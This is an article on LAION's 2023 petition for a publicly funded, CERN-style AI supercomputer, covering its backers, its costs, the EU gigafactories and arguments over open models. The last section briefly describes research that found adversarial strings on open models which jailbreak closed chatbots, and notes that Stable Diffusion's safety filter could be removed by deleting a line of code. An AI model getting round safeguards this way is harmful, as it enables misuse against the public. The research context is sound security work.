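# LAION's 2023 petition for a public, open-source AI research facility modelled on CERN

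## What the petition asked for, who backed it and what became of it

On 29 March 2023 LAION, a German non-profit association that publishes free datasets and models for artificial intelligence, opened an online petition for a public AI research facility. It called on the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia to fund an international supercomputer with at least 100,000 AI chips, and to train large models on it that anyone could use and study. LAION modelled the proposal on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The petition closed on 28 June 2023 with 3,627 signatures. The petition platform lists it as failed, though LAION repeated parts of the request in later letters to European politicians.

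The request involves a few technical terms. A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU). The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and modify the model. A company that keeps its weights private usually sells access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers. An open-weight model is one whose developer offers the weights for download. A fully open model also comes with its code and training data, which is what LAION means by "open source".

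CERN is both an international organisation and a laboratory. Chatham House, a London international affairs institute, describes CERN's main role as providing prohibitively expensive research equipment, above all the Large Hadron Collider, and CERN has kept mostly to fundamental science. Molecular biologists and astronomers have already modelled institutions on it.

### LAION and the spring of 2023

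LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) grew out of Discord chat groups, according to Christoph Schuhmann, a physics and computer science teacher at a Hamburg school, who described its beginnings to the developer site devmio. After OpenAI presented DALL-E, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, in early 2021, Schuhmann asked on several Discord servers what an open copy would need. The code already existed but the data didn't, so he suggested using a script to extract image addresses and captions from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Volunteers ran the script on about fifty cloud notebooks, using a job-scheduling program whose author turned out to be fifteen years old. After three months they had 413 million pairs.

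LAION became known for a much larger successor, a set of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs described in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). The team used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to filter the candidate pairs, and discarded roughly nine in ten. The developers of Stable Diffusion, the image generator Stability AI launched in 2022, trained it on subsets of this collection. The collection also drew LAION into lasting disputes over copyright and harmful content.

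The network needed more than borrowed computers for its own experiments. One founder, Jenia Jitsev, leads a research group at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in western Germany, and LAION's researchers applied for time on the centre's public supercomputer, JUWELS, which has about 4,000 suitable GPUs. Mehdi Cherti, another founder from Jülich, said in *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, a Helmholtz interview from two days before the petition, that even a fairly small training run quickly takes 300,000 GPU hours. That comes to more than 34 years on a single chip. Jitsev told Hahn in *Open-source AI*, an article for the German technology site heise, that JUWELS was too small compared with the machines of Google or Meta.

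OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described at length what the model could do but withheld its size, hardware, training compute, training method and the make-up of its data, citing competition and safety. LAION's approach was to rebuild closed models in the open, and the report gave it little to work from. Schuhmann told Hahn that related models gave enough clues to build a replica. In the same article, Jitsev accepted one guess about the architecture but called everything else speculation.

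The second event was the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, whose co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, campaigns for tighter regulation of AI. On 29 March, the day LAION's petition opened, Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatures.

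LAION offered its petition as the alternative to a pause, and commentators took it that way. Alek Tarkowski, writing in Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), welcomed it as a case for states to build their own AI as well as regulate other people's. Schuhmann had raised the idea before the petition, in the devmio interview, when he asked politicians and donors to think about "a CERN for AI". It would be open to any company or university, provided that experts reviewed each project and users released all their results under an open-source licence. The idea came from LAION's own shortage of computing time, though the pause letter probably influenced when LAION launched the petition and what it argued against.

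### The text, demand by demand

LAION published the petition on openPetition and on its own blog on the same day, with nearly identical demands. The openPetition version, *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), addresses the "global community" and then the five governments in particular, and asks for one publicly funded international facility. Neither version contains a budget, a site or a timetable.

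The petition asked for a facility with "a diverse array of machines" containing at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators, either GPUs or chips designed only for AI. That is about twenty-five times as many as JUWELS had. Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would run the facility, and "democratically elected institutions in the participating nations" would oversee them. The petition does not specify which institutions, or how several parliaments would share the task.

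The petition asked for the machine to be used to train a series of open foundation models in the class of GPT-4, on audio, video, text and program code. It also asked for researchers to have access to the training data, since someone who can use a model only through an API cannot find out what it has learned and from what. Read strictly, this falls short of asking for the data to be published for everyone. LAION settled the point a month later in a letter on European AI law, which counted the data, the training code, the code for running a model and the trained model itself as parts of an open-source release.

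LAION also asked for the facility to include AI safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Recognised experts would study high-risk developments there and publish their findings. LAION wanted small and medium-sized companies to be able to fine-tune the finished models (train them a little further on their own material) while keeping control of both the weights and the data. It expected government offices to want the same control.

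One public comment on openPetition is signed Thomas Dietterich, the name of a well-known machine-learning researcher in Oregon. The commenter agreed that science needed such a computing facility but complained that the petition oversold large language models, which the commenter considered too unreliable for most uses, and wanted a greater diversity of approaches. Three and a half years of progress have weakened the case that the models are unfit for most uses, but the concern about tying a public facility to one method does not depend on the models being unreliable.

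The blog version, *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), differs from the platform version mainly in tone.

| Passage | openPetition | LAION's blog |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the monopoly | "large corporations such as Microsoft, OpenAI, and Google" | "large corporations in AI research" |
| Verdict on a slowdown | "a misguided approach that might be detrimental" | "an understandable but untenable approach that will be detrimental" |
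| Secret development | a slowdown "could create a breeding ground" for it | companies and states "will make advancements in the dark" |
| States invited | the five | the five and "other willing countries" |

The blog version is more polite to the people behind the pause letter and does not name the companies. It is also more confident, with "will" replacing both "might" and "could". The sharper wording was on the petition platform early on. The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*, a news report from the first weeks of the campaign, quotes the sentence that names the three companies. So the version people signed contains the direct attack on Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

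### Authors and supporters

Schuhmann, Jitsev, Huu Nguyen and Robert Kaczmarczyk signed the blog text as authors, together with "the LAION community". Kaczmarczyk, another founder, handles LAION's medical research and much of its organisation. Nguyen, a former partner in a large law firm, volunteered for LAION and was chief executive of the AI company Ontocord.AI.

Hahn named nine prominent supporters:

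- Surya Ganguli, a theoretical physicist at Stanford
- Jürgen Schmidhuber, head of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA
- Irina Rish, a machine-learning professor in Montréal
- Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt and co-director of the research centre hessian.AI
- Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets
- Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania
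- Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist then at the chip maker Intel
- David Ha, then head of strategy at Stability AI
- Robin Rombach, the main author of Stable Diffusion

Hahn reported that these nine people backed the call, which need not mean that they signed it, and neither version of the petition lists endorsers. LAION's later letters on European AI law offer some confirmation, since the names of Schmidhuber, Rish, Kersting, Rombach and Ha each appear under at least one of them. The heise article is the only source for Ganguli, Wolf, Kording and Bach. Not all nine were outsiders. LAION's member list, *The network*, includes Rish and Rombach, and people already described both as part of LAION in early 2023.

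Several of the backers had a business interest in open models. Wolf's company depends on them. Ha worked for Stability AI, whose flagship product was Rombach's model, and Nguyen ran an AI firm. Bach's employer sold chips, so it stood to gain from more computing of any kind. The professors stood to gain too, and Jitsev as much as anyone, because a public machine would have given them and their students computing time they could not otherwise get.

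LAION's connection to Stability AI was the one that drew open complaint. One commenter on openPetition told LAION that "you are deeply entangled with Stability AI". Another asked why anyone should trust an organisation that had collected data under rules for research and then let commercial companies have it. The previous autumn, the technology writer Andy Baio had argued more generally that companies escape accountability, and perhaps legal liability, when they leave data collection and training to non-commercial bodies. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* picked up the passage.

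Schuhmann rejected the charge. He told devmio that LAION was "not a satellite organisation" of Stability AI and that the company had offered help without conditions when LAION-5B was almost finished. The help was still substantial. Schuhmann and Beaumont's paper thanks Stability AI and Hugging Face for "continuous financial support", and LAION's members could use idle chips on a Stability AI cluster of several thousand GPUs. According to Bloomberg's *A High School Teacher's Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023), which Gulf News carried in full, Stability AI's founder Emad Mostaque wanted from the start to train a product on LAION's data, and the company later hired two of LAION's researchers.

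The sequence of events favours Schuhmann on the question of control. By his account, LAION had gathered nearly 70 percent of the big dataset before Mostaque appeared, and Schuhmann took no salary and turned down job offers. But the critics have a point about Stability AI's interest in the proposal. A state-funded facility that gave away foundation models would have given the company, for free, the kind of thing it was spending heavily to make, and the petition did not mention that one of LAION's main sponsors stood to gain.

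### Signatures and submission

The petition aimed for 10,000 signatures. When The Decoder reported on it, over 2,000 people had signed, most of them from the United States and Germany, and more than two months remained. Signing then slowed, and the final count was 3,627, a little over a third of the goal.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter drew more than 30,000 signatories, at least eight times LAION's number, according to Aguirre's one-year retrospective, *The Pause Letter* (2024). The comparison is rough because LAION closed its list after 91 days and the institute left its own open, but the extra time alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The pause letter also had Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak in the headlines.

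It is unclear whether the petition ever reached a government. According to a notice on openPetition, the petitioner did not submit it, but the progress bar directly below gives 1 June 2023 as the date of submission. Both were still there in March 2026. The platform's usual steps are submission, a dialogue with the recipient and a decision, as shown in English on another petition there, openPetition's *AI That Works for You* (2025). On LAION's page, the last step is marked "failed". The notice seems more reliable than the date, because 1 June was four weeks before the signing period ended, which would be an odd time to submit a petition, and the page shows no reply from any of the five addressees. Someone may have entered a planned submission date that was not met.

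### The later letters

On 28 April 2023, with two months left to sign the petition, LAION sent *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* about the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to Hahn's *Top researchers on the AI Act*, the letter went to about nine members. Most of it concerns regulation. The signatories feared that rules written for companies like OpenAI would make it impossible for volunteers and universities to release models, and they asked for requirements proportionate to risk.

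The request for computing power was the third and last recommendation. LAION now addressed only the EU and asked for "large-scale supercomputing facilities", without specifying a number of chips or mentioning CERN. It also reduced the safety laboratories to a secure test environment for the highest-risk systems. In conversation with Hahn, the founders still gave 100,000 GPUs as their target. The new letter had stronger backing than the petition. *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), LAION's accompanying announcement, lists supporters including ELLIS, a network of Europe's leading machine-learning researchers, and the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies.

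By September LAION was no longer promoting the facility. It sent the Parliament a second letter, whose new supporters included Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Facebook. LAION's summary of the letter, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), calls for regulating the uses of AI instead of the underlying models and for rewarding firms that publish their models. LAION then returned to its usual work, and according to its *News & releases*, its publications since then include a dataset of 13 million hours of video.

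LAION signed another request for public computing power on 13 November 2025. *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025) is an open letter to President Macron, Chancellor Merz and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, heads the list of some forty-five signatories, which also includes Hugging Face and the French AI company Mistral. In the third of the letter's five proposals, the signatories ask governments for access to existing publicly funded machines, such as the EU's "AI factories", rather than for a new facility. They want capacity on these machines reserved for open-source AI and less paperwork for getting onto them.

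## The proposed facility: size, cost, control and what has been built since

In 2023 LAION asked for a machine with 100,000 accelerators, all able to work on one model. The machine was to be publicly owned, so a government renting time in a company's data centre would not meet the request. Several governments would share the one installation. It was also to resemble CERN, where states pool their money, outside teams propose the experiments and anyone can read the results.

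### Size

How long a training run takes depends on how many arithmetic operations it needs and how many the machine performs each second. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's A100, the chip in Jülich's JUWELS, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in the number format common in AI training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a well-run job reaches perhaps 40 percent of the peak.

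For JUWELS, 4,000 chips × 312 trillion × 0.4 comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Dividing 2.1 × 10²⁵ by that gives 42 million seconds, or 487 days. The same steps give the other rows.

| Machine | Peak speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Time for a GPT-4-sized run |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 A100s (JUWELS) | 312 | 487 days |
| 25,000 A100s | 312 | 78 days |
| 100,000 A100s | 312 | 19 days |
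| 100,000 H100s (the A100's successor) | 989 | 6 days |

The inputs are rough, but changing them does not alter the conclusion. JUWELS has 3,744 A100s in its main GPU section, which lengthens the run to 520 days. With 4,000 chips, the run would take 650 days at 30 percent utilisation and 390 at 50 percent. In any case, no research group gets a national supercomputer to itself for sixteen months. The 25,000-chip row provides a check on the GPT-4 estimate. Hahn reported outside estimates that OpenAI had used about that many A100s for "several weeks", and the row's eleven weeks is at the long end of that range.

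LAION asked for 100,000 chips, although 25,000 had been enough for OpenAI. Jitsev wanted several groups to be able to run large experiments at the same time. Schuhmann added that a machine built over the coming years had to aim beyond what OpenAI had already achieved. Both reasons are sound, and the second has become stronger since.

### One site or several

Jitsev also insisted on a single location. In a large training run, each chip processes its own share of the data, and the chips then combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. If the model is too big for one chip, they also exchange intermediate results many times within each step. All of them have to wait for the slowest link. Jitsev told Hahn that this requires a specialised network with a delay of around 100 nanoseconds per hop, and that sending data outside the machine would make training many times slower. Light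 takes about five microseconds to travel through a kilometre of glass fibre, so a signal between sites 500 kilometres apart takes about 2.5 milliseconds, as long as 25,000 such hops. According to an estimate in Hahn's article, training on 25,000 chips would take at least ten times as long if they were divided among machines of 5,000.

That estimate was probably too pessimistic. Google reported in December 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. It kept the constant exchanges inside each cluster and sent only the combined corrections between them. A single site is therefore convenient but not strictly necessary, although Google had a very fast private network that a group of universities would not have.

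Bernhard Schölkopf, who chaired the research network ELLIS and spoke to Hahn alongside LAION's founders, doubted that EU countries would quickly agree on one location for the facility. He also feared that one project could block the only available facility for months, so he preferred several clusters the size of Leonardo, an Italian public supercomputer with almost 14,000 accelerators. ELLIS proposed a laboratory with several centres, modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory.

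### Cost

Schuhmann gave three cost figures outside the petition. Schuhmann told Smith, in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’* (2023), that the supercomputer would cost 1 to 5 billion dollars. A slide by Schuhmann in *Democratizing AI through community organizing* gives about 5 billion dollars for 100,000 GPUs. Schuhmann told Hahn that even 25,000 GPUs would cost around 2 billion euros. For comparison, the European Commission estimated in 2026 that each of its planned AI gigafactories needs at least 4 to 5 billion euros, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

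| Estimate | Total | Accelerators | Implied price of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuhmann to Smith | $1–5 billion | 100,000 | $10,000–50,000 |
| Schuhmann's slide | about $5 billion | 100,000 | $50,000 |
| Schuhmann to Hahn | about €2 billion | 25,000 | €80,000 |
| European Commission | at least €4–5 billion | 75,000 or 100,000 | €40,000–67,000 |

Schuhmann's figures are inconsistent. At 80,000 euros apiece, 100,000 accelerators would cost 8 billion euros, well above the top of the range given to Smith. The bottom of that range would have covered little more than the A100s themselves, leaving nothing for the building, the network or the power supply. In hindsight, the slide's figure of 5 billion dollars looks the most realistic, since the Commission arrived at a similar price per chip three years later, although for faster chips.

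The facility would also have to pay for electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers and cooling can double that. A hundred thousand H100s would then use about 140 megawatts, or 1.2 terawatt-hours in a year of continuous running. At ten euro cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about 120 million euros a year, which is small compared with the cost of replacing the chips.

Schuhmann did not expect the machine to earn back its cost. He told Hahn it was an illusion to think anyone could recover the cost of training a foundation model by selling access to it, though he left open whether this applied to the American cloud giants. Taxpayers would therefore have to pay first, and companies would profit later by adapting the free models for customers, as they do with the Linux operating system. Schuhmann's slide compares the machine to roads, electricity and water. The cost was not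 absurd for governments, since Anthropic alone intended to invest 5 billion dollars in a single generation of models, according to leaked plans reported by Hahn.

### Control

Schuhmann told Smith that a "well-curated board of directors" would manage the facility and represent AI professors, open-source researchers and medium-sized businesses. Politicians and scientists would elect the board "without years of bureaucracy". It would then decide quickly who could use the machine, provided that applicants passed "basic security checks".

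The obvious weakness is that the board would consist of the machine's future users, with professors and open-source developers allocating computing time to their own communities. Research councils have the same problem and handle it with outside reviewers and conflict-of-interest rules, but those are part of the bureaucracy Schuhmann hoped to avoid. The governments paying for the machine would have no seats of their own, and neither would safety specialists or the general public.

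The plan also leaves the hardest decisions open, including how to divide computing time. Jitsev wanted researchers to apply for time, as at any computing centre, but also wanted priority for giant joint projects. On a machine of fixed size, those projects would leave less time for smaller ones, and neither founder proposed a ratio. The comparison with roads doesn't help here, because people don't have to apply to use a road.

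Another open question is how the facility would decide whether to release a model. "Basic security checks" could mean checking the applicants, their plans or the finished model, and only a check on the finished model would catch a dangerous ability that nobody had foreseen. If the planned safety laboratories found a model too risky, someone would need the power to withhold it. Schuhmann told Smith that weighing a model's benefits against a small chance of disaster required "a democratic process", but the board he described has no such process.

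LAION also did not propose a way for states to share the costs. Five governments could pay equally, in which case Australia would pay as much as the United States, or they could pay according to national income or use. Each formula would give them different reasons to stay or leave.

### How far the CERN comparison goes

LAION's founders compared the facility to CERN in a narrow sense. In Hahn's account, the comparison applies to buying and running expensive specialised hardware. Research groups anywhere could then share the work. The founders' model for sharing the work was BigScience, a collaboration of many research groups that trained the language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

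The comparison with CERN holds in this narrow sense. CERN's member states share the cost of its instruments roughly in proportion to national income. Its founding convention also rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available, which is close to what LAION wanted for models.

The comparison with CERN fails in other ways. Training runs compete for the same chips, whereas the Large Hadron Collider's beams supply several detectors at once, so one team's experiment does not use up another's collisions. Chips also become outdated faster than the collider, which started in 2008 and is still the most powerful of its kind. The A100 chip came out in 2020, the H100 that replaced it two years later was three times as fast, and the next generation more than doubled the speed again. A facility that bought 5 billion dollars' worth of chips and replaced them every five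 years would spend a billion dollars a year on hardware, not far below CERN's annual budget.

The biggest difference from CERN is that a strong AI model has commercial and military value as soon as it is finished. A government might therefore prefer to keep the model it has paid for, or decline to pay and download what the others release. Neither temptation is strong in particle physics, where discoveries such as the Higgs boson are not sold.

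### The EU's gigafactories

The EU's gigafactory programme is the official plan closest to the machine LAION proposed. The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which opened a tender for up to seven gigafactory sites on 30 July 2026. Four are to have at least 75,000 accelerators and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). In slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU had described a gigafactory as having more than 100,000.

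Those minimums apply only after expansion. Agence Europe reported that a smaller site needs 25,000 processors in the first phase, as many as Europe's most powerful AI factory already has. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) gave a preliminary figure of 40,000 for the larger sites. The slides use H100 equivalents, so if the final rules do too, a site could qualify with far fewer newer chips.

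The programme's plan for who runs the sites is nearly the reverse of the petition's. Industry will lead them, and public bodies will act as an "anchor customer", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Open Future explains that companies finance construction, while the EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment and the participating states must at least match that. The operators may sell to customers anywhere, including the big American cloud companies, whose services on the site can be exempt from the tender's sovereignty conditions. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood says the arrangement looks more like "a public subsidy for private enterprise".

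The funding is also uncertain. The Commission refers to 30 billion euros, of which 20 billion would come from private investors. Only about 1 billion of the EU's own share is firm, and another 4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that member states have not yet agreed. States do not pool their contributions as CERN's members do. Before the tender, EuroHPC JU said in a Q&A that a state whose own site is not selected transfers nothing, though it may support a site elsewhere.

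Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the date to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers is only weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for large contracts usually file at the last moment and the deadline was still three weeks away. On 5 November EuroHPC JU (2026) gave bidders for the smaller sites until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures. Bidders for the larger sites then got until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). As of early December 2026, the EU has not selected any sites. It expects to choose in early 2027, and the winners have up to 18 months to start operating, so the first phase alone could take until the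 second half of 2028.

Some bidders have doubts about the tender's terms as well as its schedule. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that the company's investors could not currently finance the project on those terms, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*. Höttges complained that operators must hold 60 percent of capacity for public bodies, while the guaranteed purchases would fill only 10 to 15 percent. Yet Telekom had just sold all the capacity at its own, smaller AI centre in Munich and was doubling the number of chips there. Telekom objects to holding capacity idle for the state, and that reserved capacity is the part of the scheme closest to LAION's idea. Vodafone and Ionos have meanwhile left a rival consortium led by the construction company Hochtief, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*.

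### JUPITER, Apertus and the company clusters

Europe's public supercomputers have grown even without the gigafactories. JUPITER, which Jülich inaugurated in September 2025 as the successor to JUWELS, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. That is about a quarter of the number LAION asked for, but the chips are three times as fast as A100s, so JUPITER's peak speed is about three quarters of that of 100,000 A100s. At 40 percent utilisation it could complete a GPT-4-sized training run in 26 days. It cost around 500 million euros, including several years of operation, or about 21,000 euros per chip. At that price 100,000 chips would cost 2.1 billion euros, so Schuhmann's range looks less naive against JUPITER's cost than against the Commission's estimate.

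No one is likely to get the whole of JUPITER for 26 days, because climate researchers, physicists and others share it. GPT-4 is also an old model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. JUPITER would need about 610 days for that, longer than JUWELS would have needed for GPT-4.

Switzerland has come closest to building the kind of model LAION wanted. In September 2025 two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a fully open language model they trained on the centre's public machine, Alps. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Apertus, about 30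 percent of the GPT-4 estimate. By the same rule BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens, took 3.9 × 10²³ operations in 2022. The training compute of publicly trained open models thus grew about sixteenfold in three years but remained below the level the petition set in 2023.

Apertus needed only one country willing to give the project a large part of its supercomputer for months, not 100,000 accelerators or an international treaty. Soofi, a publicly funded German language model, is instead being trained on a private machine in Telekom's Munich centre.

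Companies have long since passed the 100,000 accelerators LAION proposed. xAI was running 100,000 H100s in Memphis by September 2024, eighteen months after the petition opened. In October 2025 Amazon had nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic across several data centres. Oracle planned to have more than 450,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for OpenAI at a single campus in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. A GB200 chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the campus would equal more than a million H100s, over ten times the minimum for the EU's largest gigafactories. A facility of 100,000 accelerators could still train strong models and let outsiders study them, but it would no longer keep pace with the leading companies, which was a large part of its purpose in 2023.

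Measured against the four properties, Europe's record in December 2026 looks like this.

| Property | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Partly met | JUPITER approaches the speed of 100,000 A100s with about 24,000 chips; the EU has not yet selected a gigafactory |
| Public | Partly met | Public institutions run JUPITER and Alps; industry would run the gigafactories |
| International | Partly met | Eighteen EU states are buying gigafactory time jointly; the petition's other four addressees are not among them |
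| CERN-like | Unmet | States back sites on their own soil, and the tender's launch announcement does not require users to publish their models |

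## The argument that open models are more democratic and safer

LAION wanted the facility to publish the models it trained, arguing that this would be more democratic and safer. Both arguments depend on how much a developer releases and on what "democratic" means.

### What "open" covers

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale devised by the researcher Irene Solaiman, which runs from fully closed to fully open models. The steps in between include API access, downloads for approved users, and weights that anyone can download. Each step lets outsiders do more. Weights let them inspect a model's internal workings, and the data and code let them retrain it.

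Most well-known "open" models come with weights only. Lambert's Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM in this group. Fully open models, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2, come mostly from non-profits and research groups. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the required account of the training data. LAION asked for fully open models, which would have been easier to study than Kimi or DeepSeek but just as easy to misuse.

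### What "democratise" covers

The petition calls for a mission to "democratize AI research". The word is common in the field and often vague. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a survey of how machine-learning papers use the term, found that 59 percent of the papers did not explain how their work would democratise anything, and 75 percent did not explain why. The papers that gave a goal mostly meant easier access and use.

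Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four meanings, and LAION's proposal touches on all of them.

| What is democratised | Meaning | What LAION proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Free models for researchers, small companies and public offices |
| Development | More people can help build it | Computing time, weights, code and training data for outside teams |
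| Profit | More people share the earnings | Free models for small firms to build on, but no redistribution |
| Governance | The people affected influence decisions | Oversight by elected institutions, which it did not name |

Tarkowski, writing for Open Future, found two of these meanings in the petition: democratic oversight of development, and democratisation of the technology through open release. The two can conflict. For example, if the facility's safety laboratory found that a finished model helps people design poisons, the parliaments in charge could vote to keep it private. That vote would be democratic oversight, but it would prevent open release.

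Seger and colleagues argue that governance should take precedence in such a case, because wider access is only worth having if the people it affects want it. Democracies already restrict some medicines and regulate laboratories that handle dangerous material. Putting governance first seems right, especially because a parliament can later release a model it withheld but can't recall one that people have already downloaded. A release also affects people in countries that had no vote on it.

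There is still a democratic case for releasing model weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a closed model's developer alone decides how it may behave, whereas anyone with a model's weights can change its behaviour. Open weights therefore protect minorities who would be outvoted on how a model should behave. This protection is closer to individual freedom than to self-government, but the petition does not distinguish the two.

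### The five premises

The petition's reasoning can be set out in five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion.

1. Society is coming to depend on a few unaccountable firms.
2. Outsiders can examine a model properly only with its weights and training data.
3. Open scrutiny removes more danger than open access creates.
4. A slowdown would push development into secrecy.
5. So states should build and release models themselves.

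### Premise 1: dependence on a few firms

The petition warns that schools, public agencies and nations will have to rely on the "benevolence" of companies that often pursue short-term profit. Customers of a closed model do depend on its owner, who can raise the price, alter the model or withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues add that scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a model its owner has retired.

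Open models may only change which firms people depend on. The strongest ones now come from China. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, with a score that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. A German ministry that moved from OpenAI to Moonshot AI would still rely on a foreign company that German voters cannot hold to account.

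The ministry would rely on that company less, however, because it could keep its copy of the model on its own machines for as long as it liked. When DeepSeek raised its list prices in August 2026, customers could look for another host for the same weights, which users of a closed model can't do. The ministry would depend on Moonshot AI mainly for the next version, which the company might decide not to release. So the premise holds, but the problem now extends beyond the three American firms the petition named.

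### Premise 2: what outsiders need to see

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a model by querying it, but Kapoor and colleagues consider access to its weights essential for several kinds of research on interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), security and safety. They also explain that weights are often not enough. To find out whether a model amplifies prejudices in its training data, a researcher has to compare the model with the data. Researchers also need to see the data to check whether it includes the test questions, because a high test score means little if it does.

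This supports LAION's demand for full openness over the weights-only releases that have since become normal. It does not mean that everyone must have the weights and data, because a developer could give them to vetted researchers and auditors under security rules, one of the alternatives Seger and colleagues recommend for risky models. The drawback is that the developer then chooses its own examiners, unless a public body can compel access. LAION itself moved toward controlled access a month after launching the petition, when it asked the European Parliament for facilities where researchers could study open models "under controlled conditions with public oversight".

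### LAION's own dataset

LAION-5B, LAION's own collection of image links and captions, is the best test of openness. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 of its entries linked to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and that outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel picked out candidates using LAION's scores for how likely each picture was to be unsafe, and software then compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million, but Thiel considered the count too low, partly because many links no longer worked.

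No outsider could have made this check on the data behind OpenAI's DALL-E, because OpenAI had not published it. But LAION-5B had been online for 21 months by then. Many people had copied it, and developers had trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on it. LAION withdrew the collection that month and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. Anyone with an old copy can use the new one to find and delete the bad entries, but nobody can make them, and doing so does not change the models already trained on those entries.

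The case supports the claim that outsiders need to see the data, but it is much weaker support for releasing data first and checking it later. Lists of fingerprints existed before LAION-5B, and LAION could have asked child-protection bodies to screen the links before publication, as it did for the second version. That private check might have prevented the fault that openness later exposed.

Several commenters on openPetition objected to the facility because of LAION's data, mostly over copyright. One asked what the new models would be trained on and found it "quite disturbing" that the proposal barely covered the question. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures to check it against its caption. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under a copyright exception for scientific research, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal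 in December 2025. The case concerned the making of a dataset, so it did not settle whether a company may train a commercial model on the pictures.

### Premise 3: does openness remove more danger than it creates?

Openness has a good safety record in ordinary software, where many people look for faults and maintainers publish fixes. Seger and colleagues accept this but expect it to work less well for highly capable models. Faults in a model take longer to study and rarely have a clean fix. Users can also remove protections, as they could with Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. They can train a model further on dangerous material without anyone watching. If serious harm follows, the developer cannot undo the release, and criminals have no reason to install a safer version.

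One of the paper's examples supports both sides. Researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that make a chatbot obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Open weights let the researchers find a weakness that the companies behind the closed models needed to know about, but attackers could have found it the same way.

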